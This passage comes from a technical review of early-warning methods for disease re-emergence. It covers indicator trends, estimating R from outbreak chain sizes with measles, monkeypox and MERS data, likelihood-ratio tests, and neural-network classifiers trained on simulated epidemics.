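Researchers have obtained comparison records in different ways. O'Regan and Drake ran 500 simulations with falling vaccination and 500 with vaccination fixed at 96%. *Performance of early warning signals for disease re-emergence* compares the weeks around a second wave of COVID-19 with earlier parts of the same records. *Early warning signals do not predict a warming-induced experimental epidemic* compares four warmed populations with four kept at a constant temperature. This gives only 16 pairs with one population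 from each group, so a single pair changes the AUC by about 0.06.

The choice of comparison can make an indicator look better than it is. Southall, Brett and colleagues (2021) point out in *Early warning signals of infectious disease transitions* that most studies compare a disease approaching the threshold with one where nothing is changing. Distinguishing it from a disease where something else is changing, such as reporting, is harder, and some indicators that do very well on the easier test do poorly on this one.

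### What the window can distort

A long window mixes data from different values of R. In one of Brett and colleagues' simulations, R rose from 0 to 2 over ten years, so it changed by 0.38 within a 100-week window. The indicator therefore reflects an average of past conditions and lags behind the current R.

A short window measures the variance less accurately as R approaches 1. In the example, the correlation time at R = 0.5 is two weeks, so a year contains 26 correlation times. At R = 0.9, a year contains only about five, so one long outbreak or quiet spell can dominate it. A short window also misses swings that last longer than it does. The variance measured within a single year would average about 1.9 at R = 0.5, close to the true value of 2, but only about 35 at R = 0.9, where the true value is 50. The measured variance therefore rises less than the true variance.

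Brett and colleagues simulated a population of 1,000 and found that, with one-year windows, a variance of 40 was typical of any R from about 0.8 to 1.1. A single reading like this suggests that the threshold is near but doesn't show whether R has passed it. They concluded that an analyst needs a sequence of readings. O'Dea and Drake got less encouraging results when they simulated ten years of weekly reports, with R rising from 0.5 to 0.9, and used one-year windows to track a statistic closely related to the variance. The estimates from individual records varied about five times as much as the change they were meant to reveal.

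Overlapping windows can also create a false trend. In the ten-year example, neighbouring windows share 259 of their 260 weeks, and only the first and last of the 261 windows have no weeks in common. The indicator therefore drifts smoothly up or down even if nothing is changing, and this drift can push Kendall's τ far from zero.

Chen, Ghadami and Epureanu (2022), in *Practical guide to using Kendall's τ*, measured this effect by simulating 400 records from the grazing model described earlier, with constant grazing pressure. The same alarm level for τ would have given a false alarm in 10% of the records when each window covered 5% of the record, and in 40% when each window covered half of it.

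Chen and colleagues recommend a modified *Mann–Kendall test*, which estimates how much τ could vary by chance when neighbouring values are correlated. The test needs only the record, not a large set of simulations, and its estimate closely matched the true spread in their tests. Using windows that barely overlap would also help, but a health department would have to wait longer for each new reading.

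### What removing the trend can distort

If an analyst doesn't remove the trend, a change in the average can look like a change in R. Suppose R stays at 0.5 but imports jump from 0.5 to 5 a week halfway through a window. The average number of cases soon rises from 1 to 10. The index of dispersion is 2 in each half but about 5.7 over the whole window, which would give an R of 0.82 in the formula. The jump also raises the autocorrelation, because most low counts fall in the first half and most high counts in the second.

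Removing too much variation is also a mistake. A filter that follows the counts closely will subtract a long outbreak as part of the trend, but long outbreaks are the evidence of slowing down. The right amount of smoothing depends on how quickly conditions are changing, which the analyst usually doesn't know. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* (Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes, 2026) recommends checking systematically how much the results depend on such choices.

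Some methods also use information that would not be available in real time. O'Regan and Drake smoothed each record up to the known date of the threshold, so each month's smoothed value depended partly on later months. *Overlapping timescales obscure early warning signals of the second COVID-19 wave* uses windows that contain only past data, as a health department would have to.

Kendall's τ depends on where the record starts and stops. Southall and colleagues note that an indicator that rises quickly and then falls slightly can have a τ of zero or less. They also describe a study in which variance and autocorrelation became useful only in the last two years before the transition, and nobody knows in advance when those two years begin.

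### Why the first test found so little

O'Regan and Drake's AUC scores for emerging diseases were barely above 0.5, although their formulas predicted rising variance and autocorrelation. This is partly because each simulated record contained so little data.

In their SIS simulations, an infection lasted ten years on average, and R rose from 0.4 to 1 in 30 years. They recorded the number of cases once a year, so each record had about 30 values. Even at R = 0.4, the correlation time was already 17 years, longer than the 15-year window. R also rose too quickly for the theory to apply, because it reached the threshold within the length of three average infections. The poor result is therefore weak evidence about a disease that lasts a week and that doctors report every week.

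Their SIR simulations were a fairer test. Infections lasted 22 days, about 14 imports arrived each year, and R rose from 0.68 to 1 over ten years of monthly data. The signals still did little better than chance. Each record had about 120 values, which Chen and colleagues' results suggest is too few. When they simulated a gradual approach to a threshold, τ tended to be positive in records with at least 2,000 values. In records with 200 values (nearly four years of weekly counts) or fewer, positive and negative τ were almost equally common.

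Brett and colleagues found clearer trends in weekly data on infections that each lasted a week. When R took at least ten years to rise from 0 to 1, every indicator they plotted except the coefficient of variation responded clearly before the threshold. But these conditions were favourable, because R started at zero and had much further to rise than in O'Regan and Drake's simulations, and the analysts knew exactly how many people were infected each week.

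## What do the sizes of small outbreaks reveal about R?

An analyst can estimate R from the sizes of many separate transmission chains, without a long weekly record. The method treats each chain as a *branching process*, in which every case infects a random number of people, independently of the other cases.

### Adding up the generations

The import is one case. It infects R people on average, each of them infects R more, and so successive generations contain 1, R, R² and R³ cases on average. When R is below 1, the generations shrink and their sum is finite:

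average chain size = 1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R)

Few chains are close to the average. If all cases are equally infectious, the number of people each one infects follows a Poisson distribution, the usual distribution for counts of independent random events. The chance that a chain has exactly n cases is then given by the *Borel distribution*:

P(n) = e^(−Rn)(Rn)^(n−1)/n!

The formula comes from counting the infections within a chain of n cases. There are n − 1 of them, because nobody in the chain infected the imported case. The Poisson chance that n cases infect n − 1 people between them is e^(−Rn)(Rn)^(n−1)/(n−1)!. This is higher than the chance of a chain of n cases, because it includes sequences in which the chain would have died out before its nth case. If we list how many people each case infected and rotate the list through its n possible starting points, only one starting point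 gives a chain that reaches the nth case. We therefore divide by n to get the formula.

| R | Chains of one case | Chains of 10 or more | Chains of 100 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 61% | 1.4% | under one in a billion |
| 0.8 | 45% | 12% | 0.14% |
| 0.9 | 41% | 19% | 1.7% |
| 1 | 37% | 26% | 8% |

Single cases remain common as R approaches the threshold. Most of the change is in the larger chains, and the largest chains change the most.

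For large n, the Borel formula is approximately

P(n) ≈ n^(−3/2) × (R e^(1−R))^n / (R√(2π))

The factor (R e^(1−R))^n makes very large chains rare when R is below 1. It starts to matter at roughly 2/(1 − R)² cases, which is 50 at R = 0.8, 200 at R = 0.9 and 20,000 at R = 0.99. At R = 1 the factor equals 1, leaving a *power law* with exponent −3/2. Every chain still ends, but the average size is infinite because the chance of a chain with at least x cases falls only as x^(−1/2). Chains of 400 or more cases, for example, are half as common as chains of 100 or more.

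Jansen and colleagues looked for this pattern in measles outbreaks in England and Wales. The distribution of outbreak sizes was close to the one expected at R = 1 for 1999–2002, but not for 1995–1998. This fits their other evidence that R had risen, but the test is imprecise. As the table shows, the distributions for R = 0.9 and R = 1 differ clearly only in how often very large chains occur, and a few years of data contain hardly any of those.

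### The estimate and its error

Rearranging the formula for the average gives an estimate of R:

R = 1 − 1/(average chain size)

Each chain has one import, so the average chain size is the number of cases divided by the number of imports. The estimate of R is therefore 1 minus the share of cases that are imports. Suppose a health department records 50 chains with 250 cases in all. Fifty of those cases are imports, so the 250 cases caused 200 local infections, and the estimate of R is 200/250, or 0.8.

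How far could chance throw this off? The variance of chain size is σ²/(1 − R)³, where σ² is the variance in how many people each case infects. A small error in the average size shifts the estimate of R by (1 − R)² times as much. Combining the two for n chains gives a standard error of √(σ²(1 − R)/n). In a Poisson distribution σ² equals R, so

standard error = √(R(1 − R)/n)

For the 50 chains above, this is about 0.06. Roughly speaking, R probably lies between 0.7 and 0.9.

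The standard error of the R estimate gets slightly smaller as R rises, because each chain contains more cases, but the distance to the threshold shrinks faster. With 50 chains, the error is 14% of the remaining distance at R = 0.5 and 42% at R = 0.9, so it becomes harder to tell how far away the threshold is.

### When a few cases cause most of the spread

In reality some people infect many others and most infect nobody. *Inference of R0 and Transmission Heterogeneity* (Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith, 2013) allows for this by replacing the Poisson distribution with a negative binomial, which adds a *dispersion parameter*, k. The variance in how many people each case infects is R(1 + R/k). When k is very large, the distribution is nearly Poisson. At k = 1 the model gives the same chain sizes as the birth–death model of the previous section, where some infections last longer than others by chance.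 When k is well below 1, a few cases cause most of the spread.

The average chain size is still 1/(1 − R), whatever k is, and Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith showed that the best estimate of R doesn't change either. Full contact tracing, which establishes who infected whom, would also leave it the same if every case is known. The standard error does change:

standard error = √(R(1 + R/k)(1 − R)/n)

The next table applies this formula at R = 0.8.

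| k | Cases that infect nobody | Standard error with 50 chains | Chains needed for a standard error of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very large (Poisson) | 45% | 0.06 | 64 |
| 1 | 56% | 0.08 | 115 |
| 0.28 | 69% | 0.11 | 247 |
| 0.1 | 80% | 0.17 | 576 |

With k = 0.1, an estimate of R = 0.8 from 50 chains is compatible with almost any true value from 0.5 to above 1. The formula is only a rough guide here because the estimates are skewed. Most small batches contain no very large chain, so they underestimate R, while the occasional batch with a huge chain gives a high estimate. Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith found that the estimate is always too low on average, and that this bias is worst when there are few chains and k is small.

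False alarms are more likely when researchers assume that transmission is more equal than it is. Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith simulated data in which R had not changed and tested for a change at the usual 5% level. They got false alarms about 5% of the time in large samples when they estimated k from the data, but 10% to 16% of the time when they fixed k at values that were too high.

For the Disneyland measles outbreak described earlier, the uncertainty in R depends on k. *Assessing Measles Transmission in the United States Following a Large Outbreak* estimates R at 0.69 for every k, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.50 to 0.98 if k is 0.41 and from 0.45 to 1.12 if k is 0.18. Only the higher k would rule out self-sustaining spread, although both values were consistent with earlier American data.

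### Measles in the United States

Public health agencies adopted this method because it helps them judge whether a disease has been eliminated. De Serres (2000), in *Epidemiology of transmissible diseases after elimination*, objected to the common idea that elimination means having no cases, since that would require the whole population to be immune. Gay, De Serres and colleagues (2004), in *Assessment of the Status of Measles Elimination from Reported Outbreaks*, proposed instead that a country has eliminated measles if it keeps R below 1, however many cases arrive from abroad. They estimated that R was between 0.6 and 0.7 for 1997–1999, using three methods based on imported cases and on the sizes and durations of chains of transmission.

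*Measles outbreak epidemiology in the United States, 1993-2001* (2004) reports that the largest outbreak shrank from 233 cases in 1993–1995 to 119 in 1996–1998 and 15 in 1999–2001. The trend then reversed. In *Maintenance of Measles Elimination Status in the United States for 20 Years*, Mathis, Clemmons and colleagues (2022) grouped the 3,873 cases reported from 2001 to 2019 into 872 clusters. The simple formula gives R = 1 − 872/3,873, or about 0.77. Their full analysis gave 0.78, with a confidence interval of 0.72 to 0.83 and a k of 0.28. The yearly estimates of R were higher in the later years.

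The data also show why k matters. If all cases were equally infectious, an R of 0.78 would leave 46% of clusters with a single case. In fact 69% had only one, just as the model predicts at k = 0.28. (The researchers chose k to fit the data, so this isn't independent confirmation.)

The totals from Mathis and colleagues give a rough check on the rise in R. The country had 123 imports among 253 cases in 2001–2004, which gives an R of 0.51, and 194 among 1,775 in 2017–2019, which gives 0.89. Imports rose by about half while cases rose sevenfold, so extra imports alone cannot explain the increase in cases. Mathis and colleagues suggest that groups of unvaccinated people may have grown, or that imports may have reached such groups more often in the later years. If the second explanation is right, the vulnerable groups already existed in the earlier years and the earlier estimates of R were too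 low.

Estimates of R differ between methods by more than their confidence intervals suggest. *Assessment of the status of measles elimination in the United States* applied several methods to the data for 2001–2014. Three gave an overall R of 0.72, 0.66 and 0.45, each with an interval of about 0.05 or less on either side. The first two intervals barely overlap and the third lies well below both, so at least one must miss the true value. However, every method showed R rising in the most recent years, so a trend within one method is better evidence of a change in R than a comparison between two studies that used different methods.

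### A ceiling on the estimate

Mathis and colleagues also report that their yearly estimates of R stayed below 1. This offers limited reassurance, because the estimate is 1 minus a fraction and so can never reach 1 for any set of chains that have ended. The upper end of the confidence interval can still reach 1.

Chains that die out by chance when R is above 1 can look very much like chains when R is below 1. With k = 1, the chains that die out at an R of 1.25 have exactly the same size distribution as chains at an R of 0.8, but at 1.25 one import in five starts a chain that would grow without limit. The probability that none of ten imports starts such a chain is about 11%, and for fifty imports it is about 1 in 70,000. A large number of chains that have all ended is therefore strong evidence that R is below 1, but a small number is not.

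The estimate also reflects whatever health workers did to stop each outbreak. To judge what would happen without a response, Mathis and colleagues used symptom dates to estimate how many people the first case in each cluster infected, before control measures had much effect. That figure was above 1 in 2013 and 2018, so measles may have stayed below the threshold in those years only because health departments kept responding.

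### Measles in England and Wales

Jansen and colleagues reported the clearest rise in R so far, from 0.47 to 0.82. Their yearly estimates rose almost as soon as vaccine uptake began to fall in 1998, though they noted that earlier changes to the vaccination programme might have contributed.

To allow for the single cases they left out, they used the formula R = 1 − 2/m, where m is the average size of the remaining outbreaks. The formula is exact only when k = 1. Without the single cases, the estimate of R depends on k, because the analyst has to estimate how many single cases there were. If k was 0.28, as in the later American data, the same outbreaks would imply that R rose from about 0.37 to about 0.76. Both values are lower than the published ones, but the rise is at least as large, so the main conclusion doesn't depend on the choice of k.

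### Monkeypox and MERS

People can catch monkeypox from animals, and each such infection counts as an import. After smallpox was eradicated, health teams in what is now the Democratic Republic of the Congo monitored monkeypox to see whether it might take smallpox's place. Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith analysed the teams' records for 1980–1984, which contain 209 cases in 125 clusters. Some clusters had more than one import, so there were 147 chains in all. From the outbreak sizes, they estimated R at 0.30 (90% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.40) and k at about 0.36. The teams had also traced contacts in detail, and adding those data gave the same R and interval and narrowed only the range for k.

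By the time of their paper, the number of human cases had risen about 20-fold since the late 1970s. People could have been catching the virus from animals more often or passing it on more easily. If they had been catching it from animals only as often as before, the average chain of transmission would have had to grow from 1.4 cases to 29, which requires an R of about 0.97. Chains that large would be hard to miss, so their absence would suggest that people were catching the virus from animals more often.

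Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith also calculated how large a chain should be before it causes concern. At the 1980s values of R and k, the largest of 100 chains has a 95% chance of being under 17 cases and a 99.9% chance of being under 31. A chain of 31 or more would be strong evidence that R had risen. Assuming a higher k lowers these limits to 10 and 16, so health workers would investigate many ordinary chains.

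*Detecting Differential Transmissibilities That Affect the Size of Self-Limited Outbreaks* (Blumberg, Funk and Pulliam, 2014) found no significant change over time in R for Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), which people mostly catch from camels. The same test found a significant difference in R between measles in the United States and in Canada in the late 1990s. Finding no significant change means little unless there were enough chains to detect one. If R rose from 0.6 to 0.8 and all cases were equally infectious, an analyst would need about 40 chains from before the rise and 40 from after it to have an even chance of detecting it. If infectiousness varied widely (k = 0.28), the analyst would need about 130 from each period. The United States averaged 46 measles clusters a year from 2001 to 2019, so collecting 130 would take nearly three years.

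Iran had 153 measles outbreaks in 2014–2016, counting single cases as outbreaks. In *Monitoring progress towards the elimination of measles in Iran*, three methods gave values of R from 0.76 to 0.83. These estimates agree much more closely than those from the American data, but the interval based on outbreak size still ran from 0.68 to 0.97, so R was probably below 1 but it is unclear how far below.

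### How bad records distort the estimate

In *Branching process models for surveillance of infectious diseases controlled by mass vaccination*, Farrington, Kanaan and Gay (2003) used simulations to check how well branching process models work when cases go unreported or when an outbreak uses up the susceptible people around it. Missing cases can make the estimate of R too high or too low, depending on which ones are missing.

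*Missed single cases* make the estimate of R too high. One patient with a rash is easier to overlook than a cluster of ten. If American doctors had recognised only half of the isolated measles cases in 2001–2019, adding the missing 602 would lower the estimate from 0.78 to 0.67.

*Cases missed at random* make R look too low, because the recorded chains are shorter than the real ones. At a true R of 0.8 with k = 1, missing half of all cases would give an estimate of about 0.73, even if investigators linked the remaining cases correctly. Missing a fifth would give 0.78. Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith concluded that estimates are fairly reliable if surveillance catches at least 80% of cases, which many programmes cannot manage. Some measles cases stay hidden even in a country that investigates every known one. *Hidden Burden of a Measles Outbreak Revealed by Genomic and Transmission Models* used virus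 genomes to study such cases in the outbreak that began on the Utah–Arizona border in 2025.

Investigating only the chains that doctors notice can distort the estimate of R more than missing cases at random does. Suppose each case has a 10% chance of coming to a doctor's attention, and investigators then find every other case in that chain. Large chains are more likely to be noticed, while most small ones are missed. If the true R is 0.8 and k = 1, the average recorded chain would have 14 cases instead of five, and the estimate of R would be 0.93. Better investigation of known outbreaks could therefore make a disease appear to be approaching the threshold even if R hasn't changed.

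*Merged chains* also make R look too high. Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith estimated an R of 0.30 for monkeypox, but they would have got 0.40 if they had treated each of the 125 clusters as one chain. *Split chains* make R look too low. In the American measles data, counting clusters gives an R of 0.78. Counting known imports gives a higher value, 0.81, because many clusters have no known import.

Unfinished chains make current estimates of R too low, because a chain that is still growing on the day of the analysis will end up larger than its recorded size. Leaving these chains out is worse, since the largest ones take longest to finish. The bias grows as R nears 1, when chains last longer and a prompt estimate matters most. *Real-time monitoring the transmission potential of COVID-19 in Singapore, March 2020* corrected for this by adjusting the probability of each cluster size to allow for clusters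 that were still growing at the cut-off date.

*Omitting the largest outbreak* as a freak event can hide the approach to the threshold. Two linked outbreaks in Orthodox Jewish communities in New York in 2018–2019 had 1,105 cases from 18 known imports. Without them, the rough estimate of R for 2017–2019 falls from 0.89 to 0.74. The theory predicts an occasional very large outbreak near R = 1, so there is no good reason to remove it.

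Choosing to study an outbreak because it was large can make R look higher than it is. According to *Assessing Measles Transmission*, an outbreak the size of the Disneyland one should happen about once in 14,200 years under the R and k estimated for 2001–2011. This doesn't prove that R had risen, because the figure drops to once in 140 years with R and k at the edges of their confidence intervals, and nobody would have done the calculation if the outbreak had been small. The paper therefore left out the spread inside the parks and estimated R using only onward transmission from the 40 infected visitors.

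### Separate chains instead of a steady series

The estimate doesn't depend on the order or timing of the chains, so it avoids the problems with moving windows and trend removal. An analyst can combine chains from different towns or from years far apart, as long as R was similar. If imports double, there are more chains but their average size stays the same, so the estimate becomes more precise without rising.

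Estimating R from outbreak sizes requires knowing where one chain of transmission ends and the next begins. Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith found that investigators don't need to separate every chain in a cluster if they know how many imports it contains. Even this is difficult when R is close to 1 or imports are frequent, because chains last long enough to overlap. In the New York outbreaks, imports kept arriving for seven months and 51% of cases had no known direct source. Mathis and colleagues could not tell how many chains there were or how long each lasted. They could still track R from the dates of the cases, and found that it stayed around 1 for ten months.

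The method also lacks data when imports stop. During the travel restrictions of the COVID-19 pandemic, the United States reported only 15 measles cases between January 2020 and August 2021. Missed childhood vaccinations in those months could have raised R considerably without changing the observed chains. *Measles*, a 2024 report by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, found that the longest chain of 2020–2023 lasted 63 days. The country lost its measles elimination status less than three years after that period ended.

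## Should one watch general indicators or fit a model of spread?

Estimating R from outbreak sizes requires a list of separate chains of transmission. An analyst who has only weekly counts can look for a trend in an indicator such as variance, fit a model of spread and test whether R is rising, or run the counts through a neural network trained on simulated epidemics. The choice depends mostly on how much the analyst knows about the disease and how often each method gives a wrong answer.

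### What a trend in an indicator leaves out

Brett and colleagues point out that when a disease is new, nobody may know how long an infection lasts, how it spreads or how often people catch it from animals. R might be rising because fewer people are immune or because the pathogen is adapting to humans. The main argument for general indicators is that a health department can calculate variance and autocorrelation without knowing any of this.

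Watching general indicators leaves most of the data unused. Kendall's τ reduces ten years of counts to one number, which measures how consistently an indicator rose but not how far. τ can be as high when R climbs from 0.1 to 0.3 as when it climbs from 0.7 to 0.9, although a disease with an R of 0.3 is still far below the threshold.

The indicators' error rate is usually unknown too. In *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions*, Boettiger and Hastings (2012) criticized researchers for testing indicators mainly on systems known to be approaching a transition, which reveals little about false alarms. In one of their simulations of a stable population, autocorrelation rose with a τ of 0.7 by chance.

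They also argued that indicators rely on a model more than they appear to. Rising variance points to a threshold only if conditions are changing gradually in one direction and the threshold is a kind that critical slowing down precedes. An analyst who writes down a model has to state these assumptions.

### Testing a stable model against a worsening one

Boettiger and Hastings proposed a *likelihood-ratio test*. The *likelihood* of a model is the probability it gives to the observed data, which they calculate by multiplying the probability of each observation given the one before it. The test works as follows:

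1. Fit a stable model, in which the system returns to its average at a constant rate. Fitting means choosing the parameter values that make the likelihood as high as possible.
2. Fit a worsening model, in which the system moves steadily towards a threshold and recovers more and more slowly.
3. Calculate δ = 2(ln L₁ − ln L₀), where L₁ is the likelihood of the worsening model and L₀ that of the stable one.
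4. Simulate 500 records from each fitted model, fit both models to every simulated record, and calculate δ each time.

A δ of 6 means that the data are e³, or about 20, times as probable under the worsening model as under the stable one. But the worsening model can always fit at least as well, because it includes the stable model as the case with no trend, so δ tends to be positive even when nothing is changing. The stable simulations show how large δ gets by chance. For any alarm level, the false-alarm rate is the share of stable simulations with δ above that level, and the miss rate is the share of worsening simulations with δ below it.

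Boettiger and Hastings applied the test to a simulated population heading for collapse, a laboratory population of water fleas that experimenters drove towards a crash, and an Antarctic ice-core record of a glaciation. They calculated the same kinds of error rate for a rising trend in variance.

| Record | Observations | Detected at 5% false alarms: variance | Detected at 5% false alarms: likelihood | False alarms at 90% detection: variance | False alarms at 90% detection: likelihood |
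|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated population | 40 | 25% | 61% | 49% | 55% |
| Water fleas | 16 | 5% | 34% | 81% | 35% |
| Ice core | 121 | 5% | 100% | 93% | 0% |

For the water fleas and the ice core, variance gave a warning about as often in stable records as in worsening ones, so the warning did not help tell them apart. The likelihood test did better in every case except the simulated population when the manager wants to catch 90% of collapses, where variance gave slightly fewer false alarms.

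These figures overstate how well the likelihood test performs, because the records used to score it came from the same two models that it fits. The perfect score for the ice core shows that the two fitted models are easy to tell apart, not that either describes the ancient climate correctly.

Even a good test can give mostly false warnings if few populations are near the threshold. Suppose five of 100 districts are approaching it, and the error rates for the simulated population apply. At the 5% alarm level, the likelihood test would flag about three of those five districts and five of the other 95. Variance would flag one of the five and five of the other 95.

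The right alarm level depends on how harmful each kind of mistake would be. Boettiger and Hastings objected to the customary 5% limit because it treats a false alarm as worse than a missed catastrophe. Du Plessis, Volodina and colleagues (2026), in *From trends to optimized forecasts*, add that if an action has no downside, one should take it without waiting for a warning. They also argue that a warning needs a time limit, since nobody can disprove a prediction that a threshold will be crossed "at some point".

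An indicator can also have an error rate, but only if the analyst specifies what a record with no approaching threshold looks like. Du Plessis and colleagues describe a common way to do this without a disease model. The analyst generates artificial records that keep the real record's overall autocorrelation but are otherwise scrambled, and checks how often they produce an equally strong trend in the indicator. Du Plessis and colleagues warn that these artificial records can be a poor comparison when the real record has gaps.

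### Brett and colleagues' comparison

The equations that Boettiger and Hastings used allow negative case counts, as does O'Regan and Drake's approximation. Brett and colleagues therefore rebuilt the test on the birth–death–immigration model, which gives the exact probability of going from any number of cases one week to any number the next. R is constant in their stable model and changes linearly over time in their worsening model.

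In one simulation, R rose from 0 to 1.2 over 12 years, and the test used only the first six years of weekly counts. The test gave a δ of 10.8, so the data were about 220 times as probable under a rising R as under a constant one. The fitted line reached R = 1 after 10.5 years, close to the true 10, whereas a trend in an indicator does not give such a date. However, the researchers supplied the true import rate and length of infection, which may be unknown for a new disease.

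They then simulated a population of 1,000 in which R rose from 0 to 2 over periods of 10 to 40 years, and applied the indicators and the likelihood test in windows of 100, 200 and 300 weeks. Neither method won outright:

- *The likelihood test* did best when R rose quickly and the window was long. When R took ten years or less to reach 1 and the window covered at least 200 weeks, δ exceeded 2 before the threshold in more than 75% of simulations.
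- *The indicators* did best when R rose slowly, and 100-week windows were enough.

This is because the test depends on a difference in R between the start and end of the window. If R takes ten years to reach 1, it changes by 0.38 within 200 weeks. If it takes twenty years, it changes by only 0.19, which is harder to distinguish from no change. For an indicator, a change in R within the window only makes the reading less precise.

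The comparison doesn't settle which method makes fewer mistakes, because Brett and colleagues judged the indicators by how closely they followed R and the test by how often δ exceeded 2. Their alarm level of 2 is also easy to exceed by chance. Under standard statistical theory, δ has about a 16% chance of exceeding 2 in a long record with constant R, or 8% if the model only lets R rise, and an analyst who repeats the test every month has many chances of a false alarm. They took the level from an information criterion, a rule for choosing between models that Boettiger and Hastings had advised against for this purpose because it gives no error rates. Spurious rises in δ appeared in Brett and colleagues' simulation with R fixed at 0.5, though longer windows reduced them.

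The estimated dates were close to the truth on average, but individual estimates varied widely. A health department has only one record to estimate from, so its date could be far off.

A likelihood test can also fail because its model leaves something out. This model lets only R change, so if imports doubled, it could fit the extra cases only by raising R. The test would probably give a false alarm, whereas the index of dispersion and autocorrelation would stay flat. One remedy is to fit a third model in which imports rise and R doesn't. Superspreading, which the birth–death–immigration model doesn't capture, could similarly make one large outbreak look like a change in R.

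### Networks trained on simulated records

A neural network can learn from examples to recognise an approaching threshold. Researchers simulate many records, only some of which approach a threshold, and adjust the network until it labels them correctly. For a new record, the network then returns a probability that a threshold is near.

Bury, Sujith and colleagues (2021), in *Deep learning for early warning signals of tipping points*, aimed to train a network that would work on systems outside its training data. They relied on a mathematical result that complicated systems behave in a few simple ways close to a threshold. They generated random pairs of equations, searched them for thresholds, and simulated 500,000 records of 500 points and 200,000 records of 1,500 points. The network had to classify each record as approaching a fold, a transcritical bifurcation, a Hopf bifurcation (where steady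 behaviour gives way to cycles) or no threshold. On simulations held back from training, it scored 84% for the shorter records and 88% for the longer ones on a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms.

They also tested it on ecological models, ancient climate records and other systems outside the training set. It clearly beat variance and autocorrelation in six of eight comparisons. Another network, in *Machine learning methods trained on simple models can predict critical transitions*, also beat simpler learning methods that used only trends in statistics such as autocorrelation. Both results suggest that these trends leave out useful information.

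Bury and colleagues' network did little better than guessing when given the number of infected people in a disease model, and so did variance and autocorrelation. This result prompted later work on networks for disease, but it isn't a fair test of warnings as R approaches 1. In that model, nearly everyone is vaccinated at first, public support for vaccination loses stability, and infections return only after support has fallen. The network did give a warning when the researchers used data on opinion instead of infections.

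In *An early warning indicator trained on stochastic disease-spreading models with different noises*, Chakraborty, Gao and colleagues (2024) trained the same kind of network on 100,000 simulations of the SIR model. The simulations used three kinds of randomness: disturbances of constant strength, environmental disturbances that grow in proportion to the number of people affected, and chance in individual infections and recoveries. Transmission also rose in the comparison records but did not reach the threshold, which made them harder to tell apart from the records that did.

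The version for 500-point records had an AUC of about 1 on every simulated disease. Autocorrelation scored above 0.85 on most of them but did worse with environmental disturbances, where variance scored 0.82. On daily COVID-19 cases from Edmonton, Canada, the 500-point version, variance, autocorrelation and Bury and colleagues' network all scored below 0.5, the level expected by chance. Only a version for 100-point records did better than chance, at 0.71.

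That 0.71 is weak evidence. The test used seven periods in which the estimated R stayed below 1 for at least eight weeks and then reached 1. The comparison records were the same seven periods with the last four weeks removed. The test therefore measured whether the network could distinguish a record that ends at the threshold from one that ends four weeks earlier, and the two also differed in length. The network gave a warning for all the full records and about half of the shortened ones.

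### What happens on unfamiliar data

*Deep Learning for Disease Outbreak Prediction* (Miry, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) tested how well deep-learning networks generalise. A network trained only on SIR simulations correctly labelled more than 99% of new SIR simulations, but only 56% of simulations from random equations, where guessing would give 50%.

Small changes in how researchers prepare a record can affect accuracy as much as a change of system. Chakraborty and colleagues' network was right 97% to 99% of the time on complete SIR simulations, but only about 55% of the time when Miry and colleagues cut random amounts off both ends. Real records resemble the cut ones because nobody knows how far away the threshold is when the data stop.

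Miry and colleagues then trained a new network on both sets of simulations, with the end of each record cut off. Its accuracy stayed above 98% on SIR simulations, whether cut or complete. On the random equations, its accuracy was 82% on cut records but only 50% on complete ones, even though the complete records contain more data.

Its AUC was about 0.99 on a simulated disease with an incubation period, 0.73 on influenza in the United Kingdom and 0.43 on COVID-19 in Edmonton. Chakraborty and colleagues' network scored 0.41 on the influenza data and 0.59 on the COVID-19 data. Bury and colleagues' network scored 0.11 on COVID-19, so it usually ranked the records in the wrong order. No network did well on both influenza and COVID-19, and a health department could not have known in advance which one to trust.

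One likely reason is that the training simulations differ from real surveillance in ways that more noise doesn't fix. The SIR simulations had no imported cases, although imported cases keep a disease present below the threshold. Every simulated disease also had the same recovery rate, and a natural death rate equal to it, so the average lifespan was only as long as the average time to clear an infection. Miry and colleagues suggest another cause, that the real records were too short.

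Du Plessis and colleagues conclude that networks remain prone to false alarms outside their training data. They note that a network sometimes gives a transition a probability of 1 well before it happens, which is hard to interpret when conditions could still improve. One remedy, in *Learning from the past* (Ma, Zeng and colleagues, 2024), is to train classifiers on artificial records derived from past transitions, which is possible only where such transitions have been recorded. Another, in *Deep learning for predicting the occurrence of tipping points*, is a network that predicts when a transition will happen, but it also needs a record of the changing condition that drives the transition. For a disease, that would mean already tracking something close to R.

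Some newer classifiers predict the outcome of an outbreak. *Deep learning framework for predicting stochastic take-off and die-out of early spreading* (He and Jia, 2025) predicts whether a chain of transmission that has already started will take off or die out. *Koopman Representations for Early Outbreak Warning and Minimal Counterfactual Intervention* (2026) uses five days of simulated data to predict whether an outbreak will become major. Success at either task doesn't show that a classifier can recognise a rising R before the threshold.

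### Choosing a method

| | General indicators | Likelihood-ratio test | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data needed | Regular counts, with windows of about 100 weeks | Regular counts over 200 weeks or more, plus the import rate and length of infection | Records like those used in training, often 100 to 1,500 points |
| Main assumption | R changes slowly while imports and reporting stay steady | The model includes everything that is changing | The training simulations resemble the real disease |
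| Speed of R's rise that suits it | Slow | Fast enough to change R clearly within the window | Similar to the training simulations |
| Computing | Almost none | About 2,000 model fits to get error rates | 100,000 or more simulations first, then almost none |
| Typical failure | A trend that arises by chance | A change in something else, which the test attributes to R | A confident wrong answer on unfamiliar data |

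For a well-understood disease such as measles, it makes sense to fit a model, include a rival explanation such as rising imports, and simulate the error rates. If investigators have also traced the chains of transmission, the sizes of those chains give a more direct estimate of R. For a new disease, the indicators are the more cautious choice, provided the analyst watches several, because Boettiger and colleagues found none that consistently beat the others.

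A middle option is to train a classifier on the indicators instead of the raw counts. Brett and Rohani did this, then tested their classifier on mumps and whooping cough. Any classifier needs to be tested on past records from the surveillance system that will use it, including long periods without an epidemic. Because all these methods use the same counts, a change in reporting could mislead all of them at once, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it may seem.

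## How much do missing and noisy reports hide?

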